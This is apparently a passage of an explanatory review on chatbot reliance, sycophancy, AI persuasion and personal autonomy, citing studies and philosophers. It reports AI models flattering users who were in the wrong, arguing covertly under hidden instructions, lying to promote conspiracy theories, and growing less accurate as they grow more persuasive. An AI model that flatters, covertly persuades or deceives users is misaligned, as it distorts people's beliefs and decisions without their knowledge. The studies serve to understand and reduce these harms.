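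In two public collections of chatbot conversations, over 90% of the requests to understand or judge something asked for an answer rather than possibilities. Requests about what to do or say were split roughly evenly between the two. Perhaps people naturally ask for options before making a decision, while few who wonder if a friend is angry would think to ask for a list of possible explanations.

### Four years of chat histories

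Public collections don't show how the same person changes over the years, so Cheng and colleagues asked people to donate their histories from ChatGPT or Claude. Software labelled the messages and returned only the labels and dates to the researchers. Fifty-two Americans donated 140,834 messages sent between December 2022 and August 2026. About 30,600 of these were personal questions or requests of the eight types.

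Among these personal messages, the odds that a given person used the chatbot as an oracle rose by a factor of 1.40 a year. If half of Ruth's personal messages were oracle requests one year (odds of 1 to 1), about 58% would be the next year (1.4 to 1) and about 66% the year after. Requests to interpret and decide became more common, while requests for possible approaches became less common. The analysis compares each person with their earlier self, so the rise can't be the result of new donors joining later.

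But oracle requests did not clearly become a larger share of everything people typed. The odds that a message was an oracle request rose by a factor of 1.09 a year, which could be chance. One reason is that people asked the chatbot to write personal messages for them less and less often. When the two types of writing request are excluded, the share of oracle requests did rise. People sent about twice as many messages each year, and about 2.3 times as many oracle requests. So these 52 people asked a chatbot to settle personal matters more often, but mostly because they used chatbots more for everything.

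The study's participants were not typical users. To qualify, people had to use a chatbot regularly for personal matters and have had more than 50 conversations. Of the 932 people who started the first survey, 139 qualified, and 52 of those finished the study. In a public collection covering April 2023 to May 2024, the overall share of oracle requests did not change significantly. The chatbots also changed a lot over the four years, and people may have asked for more decisions because the answers had become more useful.

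### Asking is not obeying

Neither the donated histories nor the public collections show what people did with the answers. Someone who asks whether to phone her sister may be told to wait a week, then phone at once because the advice made her realise how much she wanted to. Cheng and colleagues cite research in which people's reactions to the result of a coin toss reflected what they already preferred. Advice can help people in this way even if they ignore it. Someone else may ask only for options and take the first one without thinking.

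In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues asked 520 people to discuss a personal decision with a chat partner and to report which way they were leaning before and after. Those who made at least one oracle request changed their position more than those who made none. They may have been less certain to begin with, though, so the requests did not necessarily cause the difference.

### Seeing their own records

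Before donating their chat histories, the 52 participants said which kind of request they made most often, and only 12 were right. They tended to overestimate how often they asked for help with their own thinking and to underestimate how often they asked for answers. They may also have understood some of the categories differently from how the labelling model applied them.

The software then showed each person a summary of their history, and 35 of the 52 expressed surprise. One wrote, "Am I taking away my own autonomy and giving it to ChatGPT?" Another noticed that they asked for decisions mainly under stress and went back to working things out alone when life returned to normal. Afterwards, 19 people said they intended to use chatbots less as oracles, but seven wanted to use AI more and six planned no change. The researchers did not check whether anyone followed through.

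The summary may have caused some of this discomfort by calling the two kinds of use "Tell me what to think or do" and "Help me work it out myself", since few people would be proud of mostly doing the first. Even so, when the researchers asked how a chatbot should respond to personal questions, 24 people wanted an equal balance of direction and help with their own thinking, 22 leaned towards help, and only six leaned towards direction. Twenty-five people said they used AI the right amount, and 23 said they used it too much.

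### Does the chatbot invite such questions?

People may ask a chatbot to make decisions that they would not ask a person to make. In the experiment with 520 people, everyone chatted with a language model, but the researchers told about half that their partner was an AI and the rest that it was another participant. Oracle requests made up 20.0% of messages to the supposed AI and 11.1% of messages to the supposed human. But the model also replied differently when it played a human, so what people were told about their partner may not explain the whole gap.

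The chatbot's manner also seems to affect how often people make oracle requests. Cheng and colleagues analysed messages from 1,015 people in a three-week randomised trial comparing a chatbot that flattered its users, one that challenged them and a balanced one that did neither. Oracle requests made up 5.4% of messages to the flattering chatbot, 5.5% to the challenging one and 4.4% to the balanced one. Flattery alone can't explain the difference, since the challenging chatbot received a similar share. Both of those chatbots gave more verdicts than the balanced one, and the researchers suggest that receiving verdicts may lead people to ask for more. The differences were small, however, and did not clearly widen over the three weeks.

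### Changing the replies

If a user asks whether to do a PhD, a chatbot can recommend doing one, or it can describe what a PhD involves and help her think about what she wants. Cheng and colleagues tried two ways of making models help users think through such decisions more often, instead of recommending a choice.

The simpler way was to add a sentence to the request saying that the user wanted to figure the matter out herself. This reduced the number of verdicts in all seven models tested, while saying that the user wanted a fast answer increased it. When the researchers had the models infer the user's goal, the three commercial ones picked a fast answer 47% to 58% of the time, compared with at most 8% for the four smaller, freely downloadable ones. This may be one reason the commercial models gave more verdicts.

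The other way was to train the four smaller models further. The researchers had Gemini rewrite thousands of answers that had settled a question for the user so that they no longer did, then trained the models to prefer the rewritten versions. This worked about as well as the added sentence. But the models that changed most also got the lowest quality scores from a separate program that rates answers, partly because they asked more questions before offering help.

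The researchers also showed 198 people pairs of answers, one from before the extra training and one from after. Those asked simply which they preferred chose the new answer 46% of the time. Those asked which they would prefer if they wanted to reason for themselves chose it 53% of the time, which is not clearly different from an even split. If developers train chatbots on choices like the first group's, they will be teaching them to decide for people, even though only six of the 52 donors said they wanted that.

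## Does a chatbot change its users' opinions and values?

A conversation with a chatbot can change what a person thinks, at least for a while. In large trials, chatbots arguing for a political position moved people about ten points towards it on a 100-point scale. Most of that shift faded within months, and a chatbot that tried to persuade people covertly during ordinary use had almost no effect. Chatbots can also influence users by agreeing with them or by suggesting words as they write. Most of the experiments measured opinions, choices and intentions immediately after the conversation or task, so they provide little evidence about lasting changes in values.

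### Taking the user's side

Chatbots often side with the user in conversations about relationships. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examines how this affects people's judgement. In the first part of the study, 11 models responded to 2,000 posts from an online forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's readers had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models endorsed the poster's behaviour in 51% of cases on average.

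The researchers then asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot that either endorsed their actions or disapproved of them. Afterwards, people whose chatbot took their side felt more in the right than those whose chatbot disapproved (roughly 5.2 against 4.2 on a seven-point scale). They were also half a point less willing to apologise, try to improve the situation or change their behaviour.

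The effects were larger when 1,605 other people imagined themselves in one of the forum's disputes and read a single reply. Participants who believed the reply came from a person trusted it more than those who believed it came from an AI, but it influenced both groups about equally. A flattering friend might therefore do as much harm as a flattering chatbot, though the friend is probably available less often.

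These experiments had no neutral chatbot, so the one-point gap could mean that endorsement made people surer, that disapproval made them less sure, or both. Cheng and colleagues tried neutral replies but found that people often took them as approval. In the real conflicts, some participants may also have been in the right, in which case greater confidence would not have been a mistake.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, did use a neutral chatbot, and removed any approving language from its replies in a second step. In an experiment with 1,099 people, one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot did not make them blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than one with the neutral chatbot. This suggests that disapproval produced part of the effect in the earlier experiments,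 although the two teams measured different things.

Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a three-week trial with 1,364 Americans, most of whom had 12 conversations with a chatbot about personal problems. Participants who used a sycophantic version showed no less intellectual humility (readiness to accept that one may be wrong) than those who used a neutral one. But they were slightly less satisfied with their real-life social interactions (5.51 out of seven, compared with 5.70), and their preference for advice from friends and family over the chatbot's was 0.37 points weaker. They did not spend less time with other people.

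### Does agreement make people more extreme?

If a chatbot backs whatever its users already think, people who start out on opposite sides should end up further apart. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested this with 1,500 people and 30 kinds of decision, such as how to invest money, how much to give a stranger and what a share price will do. Participants first said which way they leaned, then made the decision without a chatbot, with an ordinary one, or with one instructed to be more sycophantic.

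The ordinary chatbot favoured the user's leaning, giving about five arguments for it to every three against. Yet users who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 SD closer together than their counterparts who had no chatbot. Suppose bold investors put $70 out of $100 into shares and cautious ones put in $30, with an SD of $25. The chatbot would then narrow the $40 gap by $5.50. Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82% expected the gap to widen.

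This is probably because one-sided advice still contains information. A bold investor who hears five reasons to buy shares and three reasons not to may never have thought of the reasons against. Regular users may also expect some flattery and discount it. When the chatbot was more sycophantic than usual, people's choices converged less, but they were still no further apart than choices made without a chatbot.

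This is compatible with the experiments on personal conflicts. A chatbot can give users information about shares that they don't have, but when someone describes a quarrel, it has only that person's account. Most people are also less attached to a share-price forecast than to being right about a family member.

The evidence on whether people want more flattery is also mixed. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, 55% chose the sycophantic one as the one they most wanted to keep using, mainly because they felt it understood them and was easy to talk to. But Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the extra-sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. People may prefer roughly the amount of agreement that chatbots already give them.

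### Suggestions while writing

A writing assistant can influence people without discussing anything with them. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an assistant set up to argue for one side. According to Waldron (2023) in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*, these people were twice as likely as those who wrote alone to write a paragraph agreeing with the assistant. They were also more likely to say afterwards that they held that opinion.

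That experiment dates from the time of GPT-3, but a later study found a similar effect on other issues. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, published in Science Advances in March 2026, reports two experiments with 2,582 people. The topics included the death penalty, standardised tests and voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Participants' opinions moved about half a point towards the assistant's on a five-point scale, according to the news aggregator Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*. Most participants didn't notice the bias or the change in their views, and warnings about bias made little difference.

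Opinions may shift because people come to believe what they have written. But according to the summary, opinions shifted even when people didn't accept the suggested text, so reading it may be enough. Someone looking for the next sentence has to consider each suggestion at least briefly, and may not have time to think of an objection.

### Arguing about politics

The largest trials tested whether chatbots can change people's opinions by openly arguing with them. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults each talk to one of 19 language models. The models argued for positions on 707 political issues, in conversations that lasted nine minutes on average. The most persuasive version of GPT-4o moved opinions by about 12 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a control group. A conversation with GPT-4o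 or GPT-4.5 was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a short message written by the same model.

Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than half a point to their effect. Telling the models to focus on facts and evidence raised the average effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points. About 40% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained a month later.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a later study by the same team, compared AI with human persuaders, including debaters and canvassers. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They helped choose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. The canvassers worked for a fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations with the public.

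| Persuader | Immediate shift in opinion (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI models | about 13 |

The AI models' advantage seems to come from the amount they write. They replied almost instantly with 294 words on average, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it was as persuasive as the coached debaters. This comparison covers only typed conversations between strangers, and a friend or a family doctor might be much more persuasive than a debater.

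Between five and ten months later, the researchers surveyed 2,782 of the participants again. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, about a seventh of its original size. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, and that remaining effect could be chance.

AI can also influence what people do. In another experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to a children's charity. A conversation with the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and one with a canvasser raised it by 7 pence. When participants were given another chance to donate about four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect.

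### True facts and false ones

The people in these trials were bad at judging whether their partner's claims were true. In the comparison with human persuaders, their sense that a partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were inaccurate. The total number of claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims. In the 2025 trials, the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

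Chatbots can also use facts to weaken people's belief in conspiracy theories. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) studied people who believed a conspiracy theory. Participants described the theory and their evidence for it, and a chatbot then tried to talk them out of it. In the second of two experiments, which used GPT-5.2, their average confidence in the theory fell from about 81 to 66 out of 100. About 23% of those who had thought their theory was probably true now thought it was probably false. Among people who had chatted about an unrelated topic, such as cats and dogs, average confidence fell by 1.4 points.

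In the other experiment, Costello, Pennycook and Rand changed one feature of the conversation at a time. The effect did not clearly weaken when they warned people that the chatbot would try to change their minds, presented the conversation as a debate or halved the length of the replies, though the experiment could detect only large differences. But when the chatbot had to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument, confidence fell by only 3.8 points, compared with 10.9 in the standard version. Much of the effect therefore seems to come from good counterarguments, which a well-informed person could also give. In their original trial, published in 2024, the three researchers reported that reductions in belief persisted at a follow-up two months later.

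The same method can spread false beliefs. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues recruited people who were unsure about a conspiracy theory and had a chatbot argue either for it or against it. When GPT-4o was allowed to lie, arguing for the theory raised belief by 11.9 points and arguing against it lowered belief by 12.9, so arguing against it was not clearly more persuasive. When the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, it still lowered belief by 11.0 points but raised it by only 4.6. Part of the reason is that it didn't promote the theory in about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to.

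A chatbot that makes only true statements could still raise belief in a false claim somewhat by leaving out relevant facts. For example, it could say that some aircraft trails last for hours without mentioning that this happens when the air is cold and humid.

A second conversation that corrected the chatbot's false claims reversed the effect, at least in the short term, and belief fell below its starting level. For ethical reasons, the researchers corrected everyone they had misled, so the experiments can't show how long the false beliefs would have lasted without a correction.

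Developers' choices also affect how a chatbot changes its users' beliefs. In the last of the four experiments, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 mostly promoted the theory when instructed to, and raised belief in it by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory instead, and lowered belief by 14 points.

### Persuasion in ordinary use

In all these trials, researchers paid people to discuss the subject. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when a chatbot has to wait for the subject to come up. They built a chatbot, and 3,160 American voters used it for four weeks to get to know it. For the next eight weeks, one group's version had hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever this would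 seem natural.

The covert arguments moved opinions by 0.034 SD, which is barely distinguishable from zero. In the final survey, some of the people who had used the normal version had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income, which moved their opinions by 0.36 SD. That is about half a point on a five-point scale, similar to the reported effect of the biased writing suggestions. On a yes-or-no question about a payment of $1,500 a month, the open conversation would have changed the vote by 21 percentage points, while the eight weeks of covert persuasion would have changed it by one point. Velez and colleagues compare the covert effect to that of campaign advertisements, which is also small.

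The main obstacle was that the chatbot had few opportunities to bring up basic income. It did so in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade never saw a mention, even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about the economy. But the lack of opportunity doesn't fully explain the result, because the estimated effect on people who did receive a covert argument was still only 0.068 SD. The chatbot wrote only about 54 words about basic income per conversation when it argued covertly, compared with 212 when it argued openly. Some of the effect may also have faded before the final survey.

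Users of the covert version were also slightly more likely to call the chatbot biased and slightly less willing to keep using it, so a company that released such a chatbot might lose customers.

The result is reassuring about politics, which people seldom discuss with chatbots. In one week of September 2026, about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting. But hidden bias can have more effect when the user is already discussing the subject. In the same project, Velez and colleagues paid people to talk about social media with a chatbot instructed to present it favourably. This moved opinions by 0.17 SD, and 0.10 SD of the change remained three weeks later. People who ask for personal advice raise the subject themselves and want the chatbot's opinion, so a bias about marriage or money might influence them more than one about basic income.

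### Do people come to think and write alike?

When many people use the same few models, each person's work can improve while the group's work becomes less varied. Suppose ten people each suggest a name for a new café, and each has a 10% chance of thinking of an excellent one. If their ideas are independent, the chance that at least one is excellent is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Now suppose they all ask a chatbot instead, which doubles each person's chance to 20%. If the chatbot gives all ten the same name, the chance that the group has an excellent one falls to 20%.

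The loss depends on how similar the suggestions are. If the chatbot gave the ten people three independent suggestions between them, the group's chance would be 49%. With five, it would be 67%, slightly better than without the chatbot. None of the ten would notice a problem, because each sees only their own improved suggestion.

In Brynjolfsson and colleagues' study of customer-support agents, the weaker agents solved more problems with the suggestion tool, and they seem to have begun writing more like the stronger ones. This similarity does little harm, since customers with login problems don't need original replies.

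Losing variety matters more when the variety is valuable in itself. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024) reports that people's writing became more Western when they used an AI's suggestions. For instance, Indian writers described Indian festivals and food in more generic or exotic terms, according to *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024), a study of gender bias in suggested text. Someone who accepts a suggested sentence about Diwali may save time but leave out personal details, such as a memory of her grandmother's kitchen.

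A chatbot could preserve or widen differences of opinion by agreeing with everyone, or narrow them by giving everyone the same facts and arguments. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, which measured the combined effect on decisions, people's decisions became more similar. On tasks with a correct answer, they also became more accurate, by 0.12 SD, so some of the convergence was probably people correcting their mistakes.

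But there is no correct amount to give a stranger. If people's answers to such questions converge, the answer they converge on may depend partly on how a developer trained the model. In their study of people who ask chatbots to settle personal questions, Cheng and colleagues raise the concern that the companies behind a few widely used models could gain a great deal of influence over people's values. They did not measure whether companies are gaining such influence.

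## Can a person rely heavily on a chatbot and remain autonomous?

On most philosophical accounts, a person can follow a chatbot's advice about a big decision and still be autonomous. Some accounts require only that she stand by the decision on reflection, while on others it also matters how she reached it, what skills she has, or who has power over her.

Suppose a smaller insurer offers Ruth a job with 10% less pay and a four-day week. She gives her chatbot both contracts and a page about her family, and asks whether she should leave her current job. It recommends leaving, and she resigns the next morning.

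### Standing by the decision

The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt (2005) argues in *Taking Ourselves Seriously; Getting It Right* that a person's will is free when the desire she acts on is the one she wants to act on. For example, Ruth wills freely if she resigns to spend more time with her children and is glad that this is her motive, but not if she resigns out of envy of a colleague and is ashamed of that motive.

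Frankfurt thinks a person makes a desire her own by accepting it, even if a chatbot prompted it, since all desires have causes outside her control. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) points out that on a strict version of this view, even an addict is autonomous if he doesn't object to his addiction.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy* describes a common objection to Frankfurt's account, that a hypnotist could implant both a desire and the approval of it. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin developed a similar account with a condition that deals with this. According to *Personal Autonomy* (Vice, 1999), Dworkin requires that people identify with their desires after critical reflection, and that outside influences have not made this process "in some way alien to the individual". If an employer had secretly paid for the chatbot to recommend its jobs,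 Ruth's decision would fail this test even if she was happy with it.

Sycophancy is harder to classify. Nobody set out to manipulate Ruth, but the chatbot may have recommended leaving because she sounded fed up, and she may have taken its agreement for an independent opinion. John Christman, another philosopher, asks, roughly, whether a person would have resisted the process by which her desire developed if she had paid attention to it. Ruth might well object if she learned that the chatbot would have told a more cheerful person to stay. But she would have to find this out first, and most people in the experiments with biased writing assistants didn't notice the bias.

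Vice argues that a person can meet both of Dworkin's conditions and still not be autonomous. It is also hard to say which influences are alien without already assuming what makes a decision someone's own.

### Reasons and skills

Other philosophers ask whether a person can recognise and act on the reasons for and against what she does. Ruth's decision was responsive to reasons if she would have stayed had the new contract let the employer dismiss her without notice.

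Ruth didn't have to spot the clause herself. If the chatbot would have found it and advised her to stay, her decision still depended on the relevant facts, just as a patient's choice of medicine can depend on evidence that only her doctor has read. But this is true only if the chatbot's advice depends on those facts. In Okumura's experiment, models gave different conclusions from the same data depending on whether the request was academic or practical. If Ruth could have got the opposite answer by wording her question differently, her decision depended partly on the wording.

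Someone who relies too heavily on a chatbot may be unwise without losing her autonomy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Othello, who kills his wife because he wrongly believes that she has been unfaithful. His jealousy blinds him to the evidence, but the murder is still his own act. Similarly, someone who accepts a chatbot's wrong answer to a puzzle may still be governing herself, but badly. By contrast, Sharma and colleagues' definition of situational disempowerment would cover Othello, because it includes any false belief about reality.

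*Autonomy, ethical* (Reath, 1998) describes a more demanding view, on which autonomy requires the ability to revise one's values in light of objective or fully reasonable ones. On this view, a chatbot could make Ruth more autonomous by helping her see that she was neglecting her health, although she might fairly ask who decides which values are reasonable.

Autonomy can also be understood as a set of skills, which for the philosopher Diana Meyers include noticing what one feels, imagining alternatives and carrying out a decision. Ruth doesn't lose these by asking for advice once. How she responds if the new job disappoints her six months later is a better test. She still has the skills if she can work out what is wrong and what she wants to do about it, but she may be losing them if she has to ask the chatbot whether she is unhappy.

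### Power and dependence

Relational accounts of autonomy concern how other people affect a person's ability to govern herself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some of them require people to have enough self-respect and self-trust to form their own point of view, and other people can undermine both. This could apply to some users in Sharma and colleagues' study of Claude conversations, who called the chatbot names such as "Master" or "guru", asked its permission for basic decisions and told it "you know better than me". Some may have been role-playing. Those who meant it and were happy with the arrangement would count as autonomous on Frankfurt's account, but might not on a relational account, because they no longer trusted their own judgement.

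Other relational accounts focus on power. Marina Oshana, for example, argues that people are not autonomous if someone else controls how they live, even if they accept that control. The company behind Ruth's chatbot can't stop her from resigning, so it doesn't have that kind of control. But it can change the chatbot's advice without telling her, and the more she depends on that advice, the more this matters.

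A chatbot can also make people less dependent on others. A woman whose husband controls the family's money may have no one she can safely ask about opening her own bank account. If she follows a chatbot's instructions exactly, she relies on it completely for that task but gains more control over her life.

### Relying on experts

Most contemporary accounts of autonomy allow people to rely on experts, and few people could live well without doing so. A person who follows advice has still judged that she should. Reath (1998) adds in *Normative dimensions of autonomy* that autonomous people can decide, after reflection, to take on binding obligations to others. Immanuel Kant, by contrast, called on people to use their own understanding without direction from another, and complained about those who let a book understand for them, a pastor act as their conscience and a doctor choose their diet.

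Expert advice can serve a person's own aims by telling them what those aims depend on. Frankfurt points out that vitamins were important to the ancient Greeks, who had never heard of them, because the Greeks cared about health. Similarly, Ruth may care about a secure retirement without knowing that resigning in March instead of April would cost her part of her pension. A chatbot that tells her this helps her get what she already wants.

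Critics can reply that patients have better grounds for trusting doctors than users have for trusting chatbots. A doctor has a licence, works in one field and can lose her job for bad advice. A chatbot answers questions in every field, and its users are poor judges of its accuracy, as they were in the political persuasion trials.

But patients can't judge most medical advice either, so they rely on exams, regulators and other doctors to do so. This suggests that people could reasonably rely on chatbots, at least for factual questions, if independent experts tested the chatbots in the same way. Asking a second chatbot is a weaker check because developers train different models on much of the same text, so the models may make the same mistakes.

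People without good advisers have the most to gain from a chatbot. Ruth may think she can only stay or leave. A lawyer friend would suggest asking her present employer for a four-day week, and if she has no such friend, a chatbot can suggest it. Often she only needs to learn about the option, and can make the choice without the chatbot. But as the struggling business owners in Kenya found, a list of reasonable ideas doesn't help much if you can't tell which one suits you.

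### Can a chatbot be part of someone's mind?

In *The Extended Mind* (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagine Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who always carries a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address in it. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook is part of his mind because it does what memory does for other people. If a chatbot can play a similar role, a person who relies on one may be thinking with it, as Otto remembers with his notebook, rather than handing over their thinking.

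Otto's notebook is always available, and he trusts what it says automatically. A chatbot can meet both conditions for a heavy user. But Clark and Chalmers also suggest, more tentatively, that Otto must have consciously accepted the information in the past. Otto wrote down the museum's address because he believed it, but Ruth had not decided to leave her job before the chatbot told her to.

This argument is also a poor defence of heavy reliance because it requires Ruth to trust the chatbot automatically. The less she checks its answers, the stronger the case for counting it as part of her mind, but the more likely she is to adopt its mistakes.

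Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues accept that AI can become part of a person's mind, but they think this makes the threat to autonomy worse. A company can train an AI to keep people using it, whereas a notebook has no aims. They use the term "cognitive colonization" for cases where someone else's aims shape a person's thinking from inside and she takes the resulting thoughts for her own. As evidence, they cite an experiment in which people who made simulated medical diagnoses with a biased AI continued to show its bias after they stopped using it.

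This experiment shows that the effect can outlast the AI's help, but people also learn lasting mistakes from textbooks, which nobody considers part of the mind. People's own intuitions can also be biased in ways they would reject on reflection. Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues reply that intuitions developed with the person, while the AI's aims came from outside. This difference probably wouldn't matter to Frankfurt, who thinks a person can accept or reject a desire wherever it came from. The stronger reason for concern is that a company can keep changing the AI after a person has come to trust it.

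### Advice about values

Whether Ruth should leave her job depends partly on facts, such as what the contracts say and how secure each company is, and partly on how much she values time, money and the people she works with. Cheng and colleagues point out that such questions have no agreed right answer, and that people may need to keep revising their views as their lives change. They compare chatbots with the ancient Greek oracle at Delphi, whose ambiguous answers people had to interpret for themselves. A chatbot's specific, confident answer leaves the user less to think about.

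Frankfurt goes further. If he is right, even a perfect expert on values couldn't settle the matter for Ruth. Something is important only if it makes an important difference. To judge whether a difference is important, she needs an earlier standard of importance, and the same question arises about that standard. Frankfurt thinks the regress can end only in what a person already cares about. An expert might convince Ruth that a career in medicine is more valuable than one in insurance, and she could still have no reason to become a doctor.

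Some philosophers reject this view. They think morality consists of requirements of reason, so there could be experts in ethics as there are in logic. Even if they are right, such experts wouldn't help Ruth much, since she can probably take either job without doing anything wrong.

The argument also leaves more room for advice than it first seems to, because Frankfurt treats what a person cares about as a matter of fact, and she can be wrong about it. A friend may notice that Ruth talks about her clients all the time and never about money. A chatbot with years of her messages might detect the same pattern, but it has only what she typed, perhaps mostly on bad days, and it tends to agree with her. In any case, caring about something involves a commitment to go on wanting it, and an adviser can't make that commitment for her.

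Another worry is that people who rely on chatbots will get too little practice at making such judgements. Cheng and colleagues suggest that this reliance could erode the ability, though they did not test it. The evidence on whether professionals lose judgement after months of use is limited and mixed. Ruth changes jobs only every few years, so she loses little practice by asking a chatbot about a job change. She gets most of her practice from smaller decisions, such as whether to apologise to her sister or complain about a colleague. If she leaves those to a chatbot every day, she may be less prepared when a big decision comes.

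Advice from one company can also have large effects that no user can see. Suppose a million people ask the same chatbot whether to leave their jobs, and a change in its training leads 2% of them, or 20,000 people, to leave when they would otherwise have stayed. Each of them might reflect on the decision and be happy with it, in which case none would have lost autonomy on Frankfurt's account. Someone whose account of autonomy is concerned with power would ask why one company could influence so many people without their knowledge.

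Newspapers, schools and churches have also influenced millions of people. But anyone can buy a newspaper and criticise what it prints, whereas a chatbot answers each user privately and differently. Competition between chatbots would reduce any one company's power, unless they all gave the same advice.

### The stars and GPS

Sharma and colleagues hold that losing a skill disempowers a person only if she needs it to see the world accurately, to sense what matters to her or to act on her values. They therefore do not consider someone disempowered if she has GPS but can no longer navigate by the stars.

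This is reasonable up to a point, since people have always given up old skills for better tools, and few would be freer if they had to navigate by the stars. But navigation is a poor comparison for personal advice. A traveller chooses her own destination and can see whether she has arrived. When Ruth asks whether to leave her job, she is asking the chatbot to help her decide what to aim for, and she will never know how her life would have gone if she had chosen differently. Sharma and colleagues' exception covers this case, because they count judging what matters among the skills people need.

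A more serious weakness is that their definition concerns outcomes and not abilities. If two sailors both reach port by GPS, it counts them as equally empowered, even if only one can also navigate by the stars. The difference appears only when the signal fails or someone tampers with it. Similarly, a person who can no longer judge advice may do well for years with an honest chatbot, then have no defence when the company changes it. The definition suits a study of separate conversations, but governing one's own life also requires some ability to cope when the adviser gets worse.

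Someone who has lost the ability to recognise bad advice may not notice, because she would need that ability to see what had gone wrong. By contrast, a sailor who has never learned to navigate by the stars knows that she can't.

Even GPS has a drawback. Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues cite research in which habitual users were worse at finding their way without it. Most people may think GPS is still worth it. They can make that choice for themselves if they know about the drawback and can still decide where to go.

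### When a chatbot withholds an answer

Suppose the chatbot had told Ruth that only she could decide, and had asked what she would miss about her job. This might respect her autonomy, or it might be paternalism, interfering with people's choices for their own good. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Frankfurt and Dworkin wanted to explain which decisions deserve protection from such interference. They answered that a decision deserves it if it reflects the person's own values, even if others would choose differently. A decision Ruth makes against her better judgement has a weaker claim to protection.

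Asking for a verdict is also a decision. If Ruth has thought about the job for months and wants a clear opinion to compare with her own, a chatbot that refuses to give one overrides her choice of how to decide. But if she is asking for the fifth time at two in the morning and wants to ask for fewer verdicts, as some of the people who donated their chat histories did, refusing may be closer to what she wants on reflection. The chatbot can ask her which situation applies, since it usually can't tell.

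It also matters what the chatbot withholds. Ruth can't make the decision without knowing about her notice period and pension, so withholding those facts would make her less able to govern herself. Withholding an opinion about what she should value is different. If the chatbot says it can't tell from one page whether she cares more about time or money, it is being accurate. It would be paternalistic, however, to keep quiet about good evidence that the new employer was about to go bankrupt so that she would learn to think for herself.

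Ruth can ask someone else, so a refusal limits her much less than a law would. It limits her more if every chatbot refuses or she has no one else to ask. Sharma and colleagues warn that an AI risks disempowering users if it substitutes its own value judgements for theirs, even if the aim is to help. The belief that people should work out their problems for themselves is also a value judgement, and Ruth may not share it.

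### The dispute among AI companies

In November 2026 the leaders of several AI companies argued publicly about handing decisions to AI on a much larger scale. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would, and in many cases should, hand authority to AI systems far more intelligent than people. She also cited remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in favour of eventually turning "life-critical" decisions over to AI. He had also said that people would want to stay in charge in many cases, even if they made worse decisions. Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI argued for keeping people in control.

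Amodei replied that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he distinguished between letting AI govern society and letting it complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a drug. He also accused unnamed rivals of talking about human control without changing what they were building.

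His distinction is similar to the one between choosing a destination and finding the route, and some tasks involve both. If a hospital lets an AI manage its waiting list, the AI has to rank a child who needs a hearing operation against an old man who needs a new hip. The hospital's managers could set the ranking rules themselves, but they would need to understand the system well enough to know whether it was following them. Castro also quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who fears that within five to twenty years people will no longer understand finance, politics or science. People could then keep the legal right to decide but have to rely on the AI's explanation of what they were deciding.

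## What reduces over-reliance, and what does it cost?

Making people think before they accept an AI's advice can stop them from following some of its wrong answers. It can also make them reject right answers, and it takes time and patience. So if the chatbot is usually right, reducing over-reliance may leave people with worse results.

### Thinking before seeing the advice

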